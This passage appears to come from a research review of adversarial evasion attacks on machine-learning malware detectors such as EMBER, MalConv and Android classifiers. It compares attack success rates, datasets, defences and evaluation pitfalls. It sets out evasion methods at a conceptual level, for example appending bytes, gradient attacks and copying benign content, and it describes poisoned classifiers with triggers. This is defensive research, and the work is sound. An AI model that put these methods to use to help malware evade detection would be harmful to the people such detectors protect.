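| AT-rFGSM | 6.45% | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% |
| AT-MaxMA | 9.61% | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% |
| PAD-SMA, stricter mode | 10.43% | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% |

PAD-SMA has the lowest ASR when the number of changes is unlimited, but AT-MaxMA is clearly better when the limit is 10 or 50. A paper that reports results for only one limit could therefore recommend either defence, depending on the limit it chose.

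The new attack accounts for only part of the increase over the earlier results. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also reran older methods, with 10,000 steps per app and settings tuned to each defence. The most successful version of the standard PGD attack reached 79.90% against PAD-SMA. Even Mimicry, a simple attack that makes malware resemble benign apps without using the model's parameters, reached 67.20%. The earlier figure of 16.55% was therefore probably low largely because the attacks behind it were too weak. However, the reruns combined a longer search with changes to the tuning and rounding, so they do not show how much each contributed.

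An attack can also be weak because it ignores part of the defence. σ-binary's ASR was 3.32% when it targeted only PAD-SMA's first network, and 94.56% when it used full knowledge of both networks. The lower figure is a fair estimate only for an attacker who does not know that the second network exists.

The higher figures also need to be treated with caution. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi studied only feature-space attacks, so 94.56% is a share of altered feature lists, and the share of working apps that would evade detection may be lower. They also report attacking 3,104 malicious test apps, but the 20% test split they describe would contain only about 2,300. This discrepancy is unlikely to explain the large gap between 16.55% and 94.56%, but it leaves the exact test set unclear.

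The defended classifiers also raise far more false alarms. At PAD-SMA's FPR of 10.43%, a phone with 41 harmless apps would show about four warnings, compared with about one for the undefended network. Since the four classifiers have different FPRs, some of the difference in their ASRs may come from some classifiers labeling more apps malicious, whether or not they are.

### Rubik and the limits of adversarial training

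Adversarial training is the main ingredient of the three defended classifiers in the table, but studies disagree about how to do it. Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, argue that earlier work usually varied one factor at a time, often on a single type of classifier. Their framework, Rubik, varies the following:

- the dataset, the set of features and the type of classifier
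- how many features the training attack may change
- what share of the malicious training apps the attack alters
- how confidently the altered apps fool the classifier
- whether the altered apps have to respect the constraints on real, working apps

The study trained more than 1,000 models over six months. It varied some factors while holding the others fixed, because testing every combination would have required 26,880 models.

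The tests used two problem-space attacks: PK-Greedy, a white-box attack that Pierazzi and colleagues introduced in 2020, and EvadeDroid, a black-box attack that uses only the classifier's verdicts. Each attack started from 1,000 malicious apps that the classifier had detected, so the results correspond to an ASR over detected files.

Earlier studies had found that training on altered apps that still work protects better against realistic attacks than training on altered feature lists. Bostani and colleagues found that this holds only under some conditions. When they trained a neural network with Drebin features on PK-Greedy's output, its robustness rose by 63.6% against PK-Greedy but only 0.3% against EvadeDroid. Training the same network on feature lists altered with JSMA, the feature-space method that Grosse and colleagues had adapted, gave much broader protection, with gains of 59.3% against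 PK-Greedy and 48.4% against EvadeDroid.

Results differed with RAMDA, a compact set of 379 features. Bostani and colleagues had reduced Drebin's features to the 10,000 most distinctive, but any given app still lacked most of them. Training a linear classifier on EvadeDroid's output improved its robustness to PK-Greedy by 31.7% with RAMDA features and only 0.5% with Drebin features. Bostani and colleagues suggest that a smaller feature space has fewer weak spots, so training can cover a larger share of them. Training on one attack also protected better against another when both changed the same features.

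Realistic examples had a clearer advantage on unaltered apps. With RAMDA features, adversarial training with PGD lowered the linear classifier's F1 score from 71.3% to 51.8%, while training with PK-Greedy lowered it only to 70.9%. The neural network, which can fit a more complicated boundary between the two classes, lost little with either method.

Producing a working example by altering a real app takes more than 200 seconds, so Bostani and colleagues calculated in advance how each permitted change would affect the features and applied those effects to the feature lists instead. This cut the time to about one second per app, but training a neural network with PK-Greedy could still take around 15 hours per pass through the data.

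Training with a stronger attack did not always produce a more robust model. Training with JSMA gave a more robust model than training with PGD in 120 of 240 comparisons, even though PGD usually makes a classifier more confident in its wrong answer. Some earlier work had assumed that training required such high-confidence examples.

Bostani and colleagues also identify four mistaken assumptions in how researchers evaluate these defences. The first is that the share of attacked apps a hardened classifier catches is enough to judge the training. Some classifiers already resist an attack before any adversarial training, so they propose a relative measure:

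relative robustness = (*R*ₕ − *R*ᵥ) ÷ (100 − *R*ᵥ) × 100

Here *R*ₕ is the percentage of attacked apps that the hardened classifier catches, and *R*ᵥ is the percentage it catches without hardening. If training raises one classifier from 80% to 90% and another from 20% to 60%, both score 50, because each has closed half of its gap to 100%. The score isolates the effect of the training, but a security team choosing between the two would prefer the one that catches 90%.

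A white-box attack does not always show the worst case. Neural networks trained with PGD were in most cases less robust to EvadeDroid than to the white-box attack PK-Greedy, even though EvadeDroid has no access to the model's parameters. The two attacks make different kinds of changes to an app, and knowledge of the model does not help an attacker whose available changes are less effective. Bostani and colleagues recommend testing with both kinds of attack.

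They also question whether averaging repeated experiments makes a robustness figure reliable. Repetition takes too long when one model needs between 4 and 140 hours to train, and chance can still affect the average. They recommend fixing the random seed, the starting number that controls every random choice in training. This lets others reproduce a result exactly but doesn't show how much it would change with another seed, so small differences between Rubik's models may be due to chance.

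The last assumption is that an altered app is realistic if it still works. But a defender can clean an app before classifying it, for example by removing manifest entries that the code never uses. Bostani and colleagues raise this objection to Grosse and colleagues' attack, whose additions were all in the manifest. Resisting additions that a defender can remove is poor evidence that a classifier would resist a real attacker.

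## EMBER and MalConv: public Windows detectors, 2017–2021

Until 2018, Windows malware researchers had no public dataset comparable to Drebin. They mostly trained detectors on private files, so others could not check their results or attack the same models. MalConv, a neural network design from 2017, and the classifier released with EMBER, a 2018 dataset, became the usual targets of evasion attacks on Windows malware detectors.

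### How MalConv scores a file

Most static detectors begin by parsing a program to extract features. This is laborious for malware, which often ignores the rules of the PE format. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, skipped this step and trained a neural network on the raw bytes. MalConv scores a file as follows:

1. The network takes up to the first 2 megabytes (MB) of the file. If the file is shorter, a special padding symbol fills the remaining space. If it is longer, the network ignores the rest, as *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018) explains.
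2. It replaces each byte with a code of eight numbers, learned during training. Using the byte values themselves would imply that byte 65 is closer in meaning to byte 66 than to byte 200, which is false for program files.
3. It divides the input into windows of 500 bytes, about 4,000 in all, and applies 128 pattern detectors, called filters, to each window. Every filter makes two calculations and multiplies the results, so that one acts as a gate on the other. This is a gated convolution.
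4. For each filter, it keeps only the highest value found anywhere in the file, which leaves 128 numbers.
5. The final layers combine these into one score between 0 and 1. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) uses a threshold of 0.5.

Raff and colleagues kept the highest value because an informative pattern may occur only once. If someone hides malicious code in a normal program, most windows look benign, and averaging over all of them would obscure the few that don't. The maximum also changes little when a pattern moves to another part of the file, which matters because the parts of a PE file can appear in almost any order.

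Only a small part of a large file affects its score, because the 128 numbers come from at most 128 windows, or 64,000 bytes, about 3% of a full input. In 224 files, Raff and colleagues found about 60% of the influential windows in the header and the rest in program code, data and resources such as icons.

MalConv's score depends only on the first 2 MB of a file. Raff and colleagues criticised an earlier design that read only the first 256 KB, because a larger program could keep its malicious part beyond the cut-off. MalConv has the same weakness at 2 MB. Data appended to a shorter file replaces padding and can change the score, but data appended to a file over 2 MB has no effect. An attack that only appends data will therefore fail on every file over 2 MB that MalConv detects, and its success rate will depend on how many of these the test set contains.

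### MalConv's private training data

Raff and colleagues trained the network on 400,000 files from an antivirus company, half of them malicious. They tested it on 77,349 other files from the same company and on 65,821 from public sources. The public malware came from VirusShare, a malware-sharing site, and the public benign files came from a clean installation of Windows with some common applications.

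The network's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on malicious files and on benign ones, was 89.6% on the company's files and 88.1% on the public ones. Training the network on about two million files from the company raised these figures to 90.9% and 94.0%. Balanced accuracy doesn't give the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate (FPR), which later papers usually report.

The public files would have been easier for others to obtain, but Raff and colleagues had found in earlier work that those files were poor training data. A classifier trained on them learned to recognise Microsoft software and did badly on benign programs from elsewhere.

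Raff and colleagues expected MalConv to be considerably harder to evade than detectors that match exact byte sequences, since changing a single byte can defeat an exact match. They did not test this with an attack. Their training files were private, so researchers who wanted to attack MalConv had to train their own copies on other data.

### EMBER's files, features and labels

The 2017 edition of EMBER covers 1.1 million Windows files. Its training set has 300,000 malicious, 300,000 benign and 300,000 unlabelled files. Anderson and Roth included the unlabelled files to encourage research on learning from partly labelled data. They put the most recent files, from November and December 2017, in the test set, so a classifier has to detect programs that appeared after its training data. Drebin's random split did not separate training and test files by date.

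EMBER has eight groups of features. Five come from parsing the PE structure:

- general facts, such as the file's size and whether it carries a digital signature
- header fields, such as the type of machine the program is for and the software versions
- the functions the program imports from Windows libraries
- the functions it makes available to other programs
- the name, size and other properties of each section

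The remaining groups do not depend on the file format. One counts how often each of the 256 byte values occurs. Another combines byte values with the entropy of the surrounding bytes, which measures how unpredictable they are and is high in compressed or encrypted data. The last summarises readable text, including the number of strings and how many look like web addresses. Anderson and Roth left out the text itself because strings in benign files might contain private information.

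More than half of the EMBER model's input features, 1,280 of 2,351, describe imports. EMBER's byte counts cover the whole file, so its features have no limit on file length, unlike MalConv's input.

The labels come from VirusTotal. Anderson and Roth labelled a file benign if no antivirus product flagged it, and malicious if more than 40 did. This makes errors unlikely, but it leaves out files that the products disagreed about, and Anderson and Roth call the dataset "relatively 'easy'". A high detection rate on EMBER therefore shows that a classifier detects malware that most antivirus products already recognise.

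### The first comparison on shared files

Anderson and Roth trained a boosted-tree model on the features and a copy of MalConv on the original files, which they could not share. Boosted trees are decision trees trained in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The boosted-tree model took three hours to train with default settings, while MalConv took ten days on two graphics processors.

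MalConv detected 92.2% of the malware at an FPR below 0.1% and 97.3% at an FPR below 1%, slightly less than the boosted trees' 92.99% and 98.2%. Anderson and Roth concluded that a network trained on raw bytes did not yet match a model built on expert knowledge of the file format. But the gap at the lower FPR is only about 800 of 100,000 malicious files, and Raff and colleagues' results had improved when they trained MalConv on two million files, over three times as many as in EMBER's labelled training set.

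Anderson and Roth also tested the Adobe Malware Classifier, an older free tool that uses seven features, on the same test set. It wrongly flagged 53% of the benign files and missed 8% of the malicious ones. Its benign training files were largely Windows components, so it may have learned to separate Windows components from everything else, much like the classifiers in Raff and colleagues' earlier work. Anderson and Roth could not tell how much of the failure came from this and how much from the age of the training data.

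### Several models under two names

A second edition of EMBER covers a million files that VirusTotal had scanned by the end of 2018. Of these, 800,000 are for training (600,000 labelled and 200,000 unlabelled) and 200,000 are for testing. Elastic, which hosts the project, says the developers chose these files to be harder to classify. It warns researchers who combine the two editions that the selection rules differ, so a drop in accuracy from 2017 to 2018 may not be due to concept drift.

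The second edition also uses version 2 of the features, which adds the PE format's data directories (a list of where to find items such as the import table) and raises the total to 2,381 numbers. Elastic also released the 2017 files with version 2 features. "EMBER" can therefore refer to a feature format, any of three downloadable datasets, or a classifier trained on any of them.

| Model | Training files | Input | Published results |
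|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, Raff and colleagues | 400,000 or 2 million private files | Raw bytes | Balanced accuracy of 88% to 94% |
| MalConv, Anderson and Roth's copy | The files behind EMBER 2017 | Raw bytes | TPR of 92.2% at an FPR below 0.1%, and 97.3% below 1% |
| EMBER 2017 boosted trees | 600,000 labelled files | 2,351 features | TPR of 92.99% at an FPR below 0.1% (threshold 0.871), and 98.2% below 1% |
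| EMBER 2018 boosted trees | 600,000 labelled files | 2,381 features | No threshold or TPR on Elastic's project page |

The threshold of 0.871 applies to the 2017 model. It may give a different FPR on the 2018 model, which has different trees trained on different files. A tester who attacks the 2018 model has to set a threshold using benign files and report it, or readers cannot tell how hard the model was to evade.

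Copies of MalConv can also differ in structure. Raff and colleagues report 134,632 trainable parameters, while Anderson and Roth's copy has about a million, although they followed the published design and checked it with Raff's team. The larger number fits that design better, because its two sets of 128 filters, each covering 500 bytes with eight numbers per byte, already require 1,024,000 parameters. The copy in *Adversarial Malware Binaries* pads short files with zeros, which are also ordinary byte values, while other copies use a separate padding symbol.

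MalConv2 is a separate, later network by Raff and others. It can handle inputs of around 100 million bytes, according to *Intra-Section Code Cave Injection for Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Windows PE Malware* (2024), which tests attacks on MalConv and MalConv2. An attack result for "MalConv" is reproducible only if the paper identifies the trained weights, the input length and the threshold.

### SOREL-20M: more files and disarmed malware

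In *SOREL-20M*, Harang and Rudd (2020) describe a dataset of nearly 20 million Windows files from the security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs. They considered EMBER too small and too easy a test to rank good detectors, and objected that researchers could not easily produce realistic attacks with only its features.

The files in SOREL-20M date from January 2017 to April 2019, and Harang and Rudd suggest splitting them by the date ReversingLabs first saw each one. The test set has about 2.8 million benign files, so a classifier with an FPR of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 2,800 of them, compared with 100 in EMBER's test set. At an FPR of 0.01%, it would wrongly flag about 280, compared with ten in EMBER's. SOREL-20M can therefore support comparisons at thresholds where EMBER's results would depend heavily on chance.

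Every file comes with version 2 EMBER features and a label based on several sources. Harang and Rudd also released ten trained classifiers, five boosted trees and five neural networks. The five models of each type differ only in their random seeds, so a tester can attack all five of one type and measure how much the attack success rate (ASR) varies by chance.

The release includes 9.9 million malicious files, which Sophos disarmed by changing two header values so that Windows will not run them. The trade publication SecurityWeek quotes the company as saying that restoring the originals would take "knowledge, skill, and time".

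Disarmed files are enough to test static classifiers, which never run a program. Researchers can also use them to develop new features. But a tester who alters a disarmed file cannot run it to check that it still works, and a file that cannot run is not a complete problem-space attack. A raw-byte network trained on disarmed files and ordinary benign programs could also separate the two classes by the changed header values alone.

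Harang and Rudd did not release the benign files. They acknowledge that this hinders direct comparisons between models that use new features, because calculating a false positive rate requires benign files.

### BODMAS: newer malware with dates and families

*BODMAS* (Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues, 2021) is much smaller than EMBER, but it is more recent and gives the date each file first appeared. It contains 57,293 malicious and 77,142 benign files from the security company Blue Hexagon. The malware dates from August 2019 to September 2020, and software maintained by the company's analysts sorted it into 581 families. EMBER's family names are less reliable. One common family, with 8,417 files, is called "high", apparently because software misread the antivirus verdict "Malicious (High Confidence)" as a name.

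Anyone can download the BODMAS feature vectors, which contain the same 2,381 features as the 2018 edition of EMBER. According to the *BODMAS Malware Dataset* page, researchers can get the original malware files if they apply by email, prove their affiliation and agree not to share them. With these files, a tester can alter real malware and check whether it still runs. The benign files are again not included.

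Yang and colleagues tested older classifiers on each month of the new data. They used the released SOREL-20M models and trained boosted trees on EMBER and on UCSB-Packed, a dataset of mostly compressed or disguised programs. They set each classifier's threshold to give an FPR of 0.1% on files from its own dataset.

| Classifier | F1 on its own dataset | F1, October 2019 | F1, September 2020 | Highest monthly FPR |
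|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER, boosted trees | 98.62% | 94.87% | 92.14% | 0.18% |
| SOREL-20M, boosted trees | 98.79% | 97.67% | 95.70% | 4.82% |
| SOREL-20M, neural network | 98.01% | 94.79% | 82.88% | 6.68% |
| UCSB-Packed, boosted trees | 92.14% | 71.13% | 55.97% | 0.33% |

All four lost accuracy, but not steadily. The EMBER model did better from April to June 2020 than in the first month. The SOREL-20M trees kept the highest F1 score throughout, but in February 2020 they wrongly flagged nearly 5% of benign files, almost 50 times the intended rate. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tested a different detector and also found that false alarms rose in January and February 2020. Since several unrelated models performed poorly in those two months, the benign files collected then were probably unusual.

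A new classifier trained on roughly the first month of BODMAS beat the EMBER model in every later month, despite having far less training data. Its newer training files probably helped, but it may also have benefited from being trained and tested on files from the same company. In October 2019, it missed 43% of the malware from new families, compared with 3.4% from families in its training data. Its miss rate for families in its training data never exceeded 6% over the whole year.

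Yang and colleagues also found that the EMBER model's F1 score stayed above 97% when they labelled only 1% of each month's files and retrained the model with them. An attack success rate measured against the unchanged model may therefore describe a detector that an attentive operator would no longer use.

### The TrojAI malware models

The releases described so far let testers study evasion, but NIST's 2024 set of trained models, *cyber-pe-aug2024*, is for studying poisoning. NIST released it for TrojAI, a programme in which participants write software to tell poisoned models from clean ones.

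The set has 1,386 networks, all based on MalConv, in three equal groups for training, testing and a final check. Half are poisoned, meaning they were trained to give a particular wrong answer whenever a file contains a hidden marker, called a trigger. The networks also differ in the size of the byte codes, the size and number of filters, and the training settings, so a method that recognises only one version of MalConv should not do well.

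Each of these networks identifies the packer used on a piece of malware. A packer is a tool that compresses or encrypts a program and unpacks it when it runs. The trigger makes a poisoned network output UPX, a common packer, whatever the file contains. The set can be used to measure how often a method correctly flags poisoned models and how often it wrongly flags clean ones, but not to measure evasion ASR, because every input is malware and no output means "benign".

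NIST bans participants from submitting malware to its servers, and the download contains none. For each example, the download includes a hash (a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents) that researchers can use to find the malware elsewhere. For poisoned examples, it also includes a patch that adds the trigger to the original file.

### Why complete collections are rare

Copyright often prevents researchers from sharing benign programs, which are mostly commercial software. Sharing malware is unlikely to lead to a copyright lawsuit, but the files can do harm if recipients don't take the right precautions. Anderson and Roth note that VirusTotal's terms prohibit customers from sharing files they download and restrict the publication of individual antivirus products' verdicts. Experts could check labels by hand instead, but this would take far too long for a million files.

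Releasing features and hashes avoids most of these problems but limits the tests that others can run. With features alone, a tester can train classifiers and run feature-space attacks. A problem-space attack requires the malicious files, and MalConv cannot even score a sample without its file. Testing a new raw-byte network also requires benign files for training and for setting the threshold.

A list of hashes is useful only to researchers who can get the files. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021) reports that the programs behind EMBER 2018 total 1.1 terabytes and that researchers can download them from VirusTotal. Downloads on that scale require a paid subscription, so a university without one may have to use a small part of the dataset or different files.

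*RS-Del* (2023), which tests a defence for raw-byte classifiers, shows how researchers get around this. One of its datasets combines malware found on VirusShare using published hashes with programs taken from a virtual machine and assumed to be benign. The other, first used in earlier research on attacks, is a sample of the files submitted to VirusTotal over two weeks in 2020. It labels files malicious if at least 40 products flagged them and benign if none did, which is almost the same rule as EMBER's. The first method is cheap but risks the bias towards Microsoft's software that Raff and colleagues had found. The second avoids that risk, but outsiders cannot easily reproduce it.

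Microsoft had tried another compromise in 2015, when it released 10,868 malicious files for a contest with their headers removed. The files cannot run without headers, and testers cannot use them to study a detector like MalConv, which gets more than half its information from the headers. The release also had no benign files.

### Attacking 2018 models in 2026

Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, used five attack tools to produce more than 77,000 altered malicious programs and measured their success against the EMBER 2018 model. They took the model's weights from the download package of MAB-Malware, one of the five tools. Outside evasion research, *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection* (2026) still uses the 2018 EMBER features, and *Bytes to Threats* (2026), on a newer type of raw-byte network,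 starts its account of earlier work with MalConv.

The best reason to keep attacking the old models is that new results can be compared with earlier ones. Many attack tools have published results against EMBER, so the developer of a new tool can run it on the same weights and see whether it does better. Old models are also useful for checking that an attack tool works, as Li and colleagues did when they tried their copy of MalGuise on MalConv. Current commercial products are unsuitable for this because their makers keep the models secret and update them often.

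The argument against using these models is that they no longer detect much current malware. Before any alteration, the EMBER model detected only 42.1% of the malware that Košťál and Jureček had sorted by family, and 73.4% of the malware sorted by type. An ASR over all files would have counted the other 57.9% of the first group as successes without any attack. An ASR over detected files avoids this problem but leaves out more than half of that group, and the remaining files are probably those that most resemble malware from 2018. The model's age is unlikely to be the only cause of the low detection rate, since the same model did much better on the second group. The rate also depends on the malware families in each group and on the detection threshold.

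The software is also ageing. EMBER 2018 features require version 0.9.0 of LIEF, the library that parses the files, and Elastic warns that a model trained with one version can give unpredictable results with another. Joyce and colleagues point out that version 0.9.0 needs Python 3.6, which is long out of date. If a tester installs a newer version of LIEF, the measured ASR may partly reflect changes in the library. Elastic closed the EMBER project to further changes in April 2026.

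Updating the model alone would not make the test realistic. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) explains that commercial products typically check a file against known patterns, then apply a static classifier, and run the file in isolation if they are still unsure. EMBER and MalConv correspond only to the static classifier, so a complete product might still detect an altered program that gets past either of them.

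A tester can compare an old model with a new one by attacking both with the same tool. Košťál and Jureček did this with one of their five tools, MalwareTotal, running it against the 2018 model and the one released with EMBER2024.

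## What attacks scored against EMBER and MalConv, 2018–2023

Published success rates against EMBER and MalConv run from 10% to almost 99%, but the tests behind them used different files, budgets and ways of counting, and often different versions of the models. The main results come from six attacks:

- Kolosnjaji and colleagues, in *Adversarial Malware Binaries*, add bytes to the end of a file and use the network's own parameters to choose values that lower its score.
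- gym-malware, which Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, picks from a list of changes that should leave the program working. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward.
- GAMMA, which Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2020) describe in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, copies content from benign programs into the malicious file. A genetic search, which repeatedly combines and varies the best attempts so far, decides what to copy.
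- MAB-Malware, from Song, Li and colleagues (2020), in *MAB-MALWARE*, also picks from a list of changes, and it reuses inserted content that worked on earlier files.
- AMG, from *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023), uses reinforcement learning with changes chosen to keep the altered program valid.
- MalwareTotal, which He and colleagues presented in 2024, uses reinforcement learning with a longer list of changes.

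The figures for AMG and MalwareTotal in the table come from summaries by Košťál and Jureček, which omit the number of files and the denominator.

| Attack | Target model | Malicious files | Access and budget | Counted over | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolosnjaji and colleagues | MalConv, trained on about 6,600 files | 200, from VirusShare and other sources | White-box, up to 10,000 added bytes | Apparently all files | 60% |
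| gym-malware | Boosted trees, trained on 100,000 files | Up to 200 from each of four sets | Verdict only, up to 10 changes | Detected files | 10% to 24% |
| GAMMA | EMBER boosted trees | 500, from VirusTotal | Score, 500 queries, 1.2 MB added on average | Apparently all files | 86% |
| GAMMA | MalConv, trained on EMBER's files | The same 500 | Score, 500 queries, 0.9 MB added on average | Apparently all files | 96% |
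| MAB-Malware | EMBER, contest version | 5,000, from VirusTotal | Verdict only, 60 attempts | Detected files | 74.4% |
| MAB-Malware | MalConv, contest version | The same 5,000 | Verdict only, 60 attempts | Detected files | 97.72% |
| AMG | EMBER | – | Black-box | – | 53.84% |
| AMG | MalConv | – | Transfer from EMBER | – | 11.41% |
| MalwareTotal | EMBER | – | Black-box | – | 98.67% |

The gym-malware result is for an older model, though it is often listed with the EMBER results. Demetrio and colleagues call that model a "primordial version" of EMBER's classifier, trained on fewer files. At its threshold, the model had a false positive rate (FPR) of about 1% and a true positive rate (TPR) of 90%.

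The two AMG figures measure different things. AMG learned to evade EMBER, and 11.41% is the share of files that evaded MalConv after the same trained tool altered them. AMG could also make more changes to each file than gym-malware could, at least in *Combining Generators of Adversarial Malware Examples to Increase Evasion Rate* (2023), where the limit was 50.

### Files that passed before the attack

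Demetrio and colleagues report the percentage of malware each model still detected after the attack, so the GAMMA rates in the table are 100% minus those figures. They drew the 500 files at random from a larger collection and do not mention removing files that the models already missed. EMBER detected 95% of the unaltered malware in that collection, and MalConv detected 69%.

The rule that links the TPR before and after an attack gives an approximate attack success rate (ASR) over detected files. For the strongest version of GAMMA, this ASR is 85% on EMBER and 94% on MalConv, close to the rates in the table. Counting only detected files matters much more for a weaker attack. When GAMMA only appended content and the search heavily penalised added size, 37% of the files evaded MalConv, but the attack had lowered detection only from 69% to 63%, an ASR of about 9% over detected files.

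Kolosnjaji and colleagues' result probably needs a similar correction. Their copy of MalConv detected an average of 84.7% of malware without an attack, and they do not mention excluding the files it missed. If their 200 files were typical, a 60% evasion rate over all 200 corresponds to about 53% over the files detected before the attack. The 53% is rough because the detection rate varied widely between their three training runs.

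Some researchers define success more strictly. *Single-Shot Black-Box Adversarial Attacks Against Malware Detectors* (2021) tests attacks on MalConv with 6,037 malicious files and counts a success only if the altered file evades detection and still works. The success rate is calculated over all submitted files, so a broken file lowers it.

The detection thresholds differ too. Demetrio and colleagues' thresholds gave a false positive rate of 3.9% for EMBER and 3.5% for MalConv, so their attack had to lower scores further than it would have at a rate of 0.1%.

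### One attack on three copies of MalConv

Octavian Suciu, Scott Coull and Jeffrey Johns suspected that attack results on small datasets might not hold for a detector trained on a commercial scale. In *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, they ran the same attacks on three copies of MalConv that differed in their training data:

- The small set had 4,000 benign and 4,598 malicious files, to resemble the one Kolosnjaji and colleagues had used.
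- The EMBER copy was the trained network released with that dataset.
- The largest set had 12.5 million files, including 2.2 million malicious ones, from VirusTotal, ReversingLabs and the security company FireEye.

The network trained on the largest set was 89% accurate on 3.8 million newer files, compared with 73% on the same files for the one trained on the small set.

The attacks used 400 malicious files, picked at random from those the model under attack detected. Each file was under 990,000 bytes, which left room to add data within MalConv's 2 MB input. The main attack was a one-step gradient method. It calculates once how a small change to each input value would affect the score (the gradient), then uses the result to set all the added bytes together.

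| Bytes added to the end of the file | Small set | EMBER | Largest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 random bytes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 bytes copied from benign files | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 500 bytes, one-step gradient | 1% | 13% | 13% |
| 2,000 bytes, one-step gradient | 2% | 18% | 30% |
| 5,000 bytes, one-step gradient | 2% | 26% | 52% |
| 10,000 bytes, one-step gradient | 1% | 33% | 71% |

The gradient attack almost always failed against the least accurate network and worked best against the one with the most training data. Suciu and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting, meaning the network had learned peculiarities of its few training files instead of general patterns. They suggest that a single gradient calculation is a poor guide to changing many bytes at once in such a network. A network with more training data learns more about how bytes work in sequence, which makes the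 calculation more useful to an attacker.

The 1% rate is therefore poor evidence that the small network was hard to evade. Suciu and colleagues expected an attack that recalculated the gradient after each changed byte to do better. Copying bytes from benign files, which needs no gradient, worked better on the small network than on the other two. A tester using only the gradient attack would have ranked the three networks in the opposite order from one using only copied bytes.

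Suciu and colleagues did not test their explanation separately. The comparison between the small and largest sets supports it best, because they sampled the small set from the same collection and used the same training code. Another team trained the EMBER copy on different files, so the size of its training set may not be the only reason its rate fell between the other two.

Appending data can get malware past MalConv because the network keeps only the highest value from each filter. Appending 10,000 bytes fills only 20 of the network's 500-byte windows, but one window can supply the highest value for several filters. The added data can then replace evidence from the original program, and the network does not account for its position at the end of the file.

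An attack's success also depends on where the changed bytes are. Suciu and colleagues changed only unused bytes already inside the file, and with about 1,000 changed bytes they evaded the network trained on the largest set 27% of the time. Appending that many bytes succeeded about 20% of the time. But files have limited unused space, so changing unused bytes reached a maximum of 28%, compared with 71% for appending. A 1,000-byte limit therefore restricts appending more than it restricts changing unused bytes.

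Files altered to evade one copy of MalConv rarely evaded another. Suciu and colleagues tested files that evaded the EMBER copy on the copy trained on the largest dataset, and vice versa, and at most 2 of 400 evaded the second copy. Two research teams that attack different copies of MalConv with the same files can therefore learn little about each other's model.

Suciu and colleagues also rebuilt Kolosnjaji and colleagues' attack from its published description, and it evaded none of the three networks. One known difference is that Kolosnjaji and colleagues filled short files with zeros, while Suciu and colleagues used MalConv's separate padding symbol. The rebuilt attack also tended to cycle through the same byte values. Neither observation fully explains the drop in evasion from 60% to zero. Kolosnjaji and colleagues had suggested that their small training set and shorter input, of about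 1 MB, might have made evasion easier.

Other copies of MalConv differ even more from the original. For *MultiEvasion*, Liu, Sun and colleagues trained one on only 1,400 files and cut its input to 102,400 bytes, about 5% of the original length. With their white-box attack, 99.5% of the files evaded two neural networks at once, but only 18.3% evaded three.

### The same tools run by other teams

Song and colleagues ran GAMMA on their own 5,000 files, and MalwareTotal's developers later ran GAMMA and MAB-Malware for comparison. Where the source specifies the version of GAMMA, the table shows rates for the one that sees only verdicts. Košťál and Jureček do not say which version the MalwareTotal comparison used.

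| Who ran the test | GAMMA on EMBER | MAB-Malware on EMBER | GAMMA on MalConv | MAB-Malware on MalConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demetrio and colleagues | 79% | – | 96% | – |
| Song and colleagues | 50.0% | 74.4% | 63.6% | 97.72% |
| MalwareTotal's developers | 74.26% | 76.52% | – | – |

GAMMA's evasion rate on EMBER was 79% in the test by its developers, Demetrio and colleagues, but 50.0% in Song and colleagues' test. The difference in denominators explains almost none of this gap, because counting only the files EMBER detected before the attack lowers the 79% to about 78%. A smaller query budget is also unlikely to be the whole reason, since Demetrio and colleagues reached 69% with 30 queries.

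The choice of benign content may have affected the results. Demetrio and colleagues gave GAMMA material from 75 sections of benign programs, up to 2.5 MB in all, and a team that selects different material is in effect running a different attack. The malware also differed. Song and colleagues kept only files that more than 80% of VirusTotal's antivirus products flagged and that behaved maliciously in a test environment, and such blatant malware may be harder to disguise.

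MAB-Malware's success rate against EMBER hardly changed between Song and colleagues' test (74.4%) and another team's MalwareTotal comparison (76.52%), but its lead over GAMMA shrank from 24 percentage points to about 2.

In 2024, *Evaluating Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Machine Learning Models for Windows PE Malware* repeated earlier attacks on files collected by searching for programs from 2021 onwards. Before any attack, MalConv missed 37.8% of this newer malware at an FPR of 1.5%. An EMBER-style boosted-tree model missed 12.8% at an FPR of 1.3%.

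GAMMA was again the most effective attack against the boosted trees, but it made them miss only 1,266 more files, compared with 6,857 more for MalConv. In Demetrio and colleagues' test, the two models had been almost equally easy to evade. The change could come from the newer files, different attack settings, or both.

The same study tried four white-box attacks, each of which increased the number of files MalConv missed by between 3,423 and 7,951. Against the boosted trees, the largest increase was 306, and two of the attacks slightly reduced the number of missed files. The study presumably prepared these attacks on MalConv, since decision trees have no gradient to follow. If so, the results are another example of attacks transferring poorly between different kinds of model.

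### Random changes as a baseline

An attack can have a high success rate because it chooses its changes well or because its target is easy to evade. A tester can distinguish the two by running a random baseline, which makes the same kinds of changes within the same budget but chooses among them at random. The baseline's success rate shows how easily random changes evade the target, and the difference between the two rates shows how much the attack's method of choosing adds.

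In Anderson and colleagues' test of gym-malware, the trained software evaded detection with 24% of general malware, and random changes did so with 23%. The rates were 12% and 9% for ransomware, 10% and 9% for a virus family called Virut, and 19% and 18% for adware called BrowseFox. Each set had at most 200 files, so the largest lead is about six files and the others are about two. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

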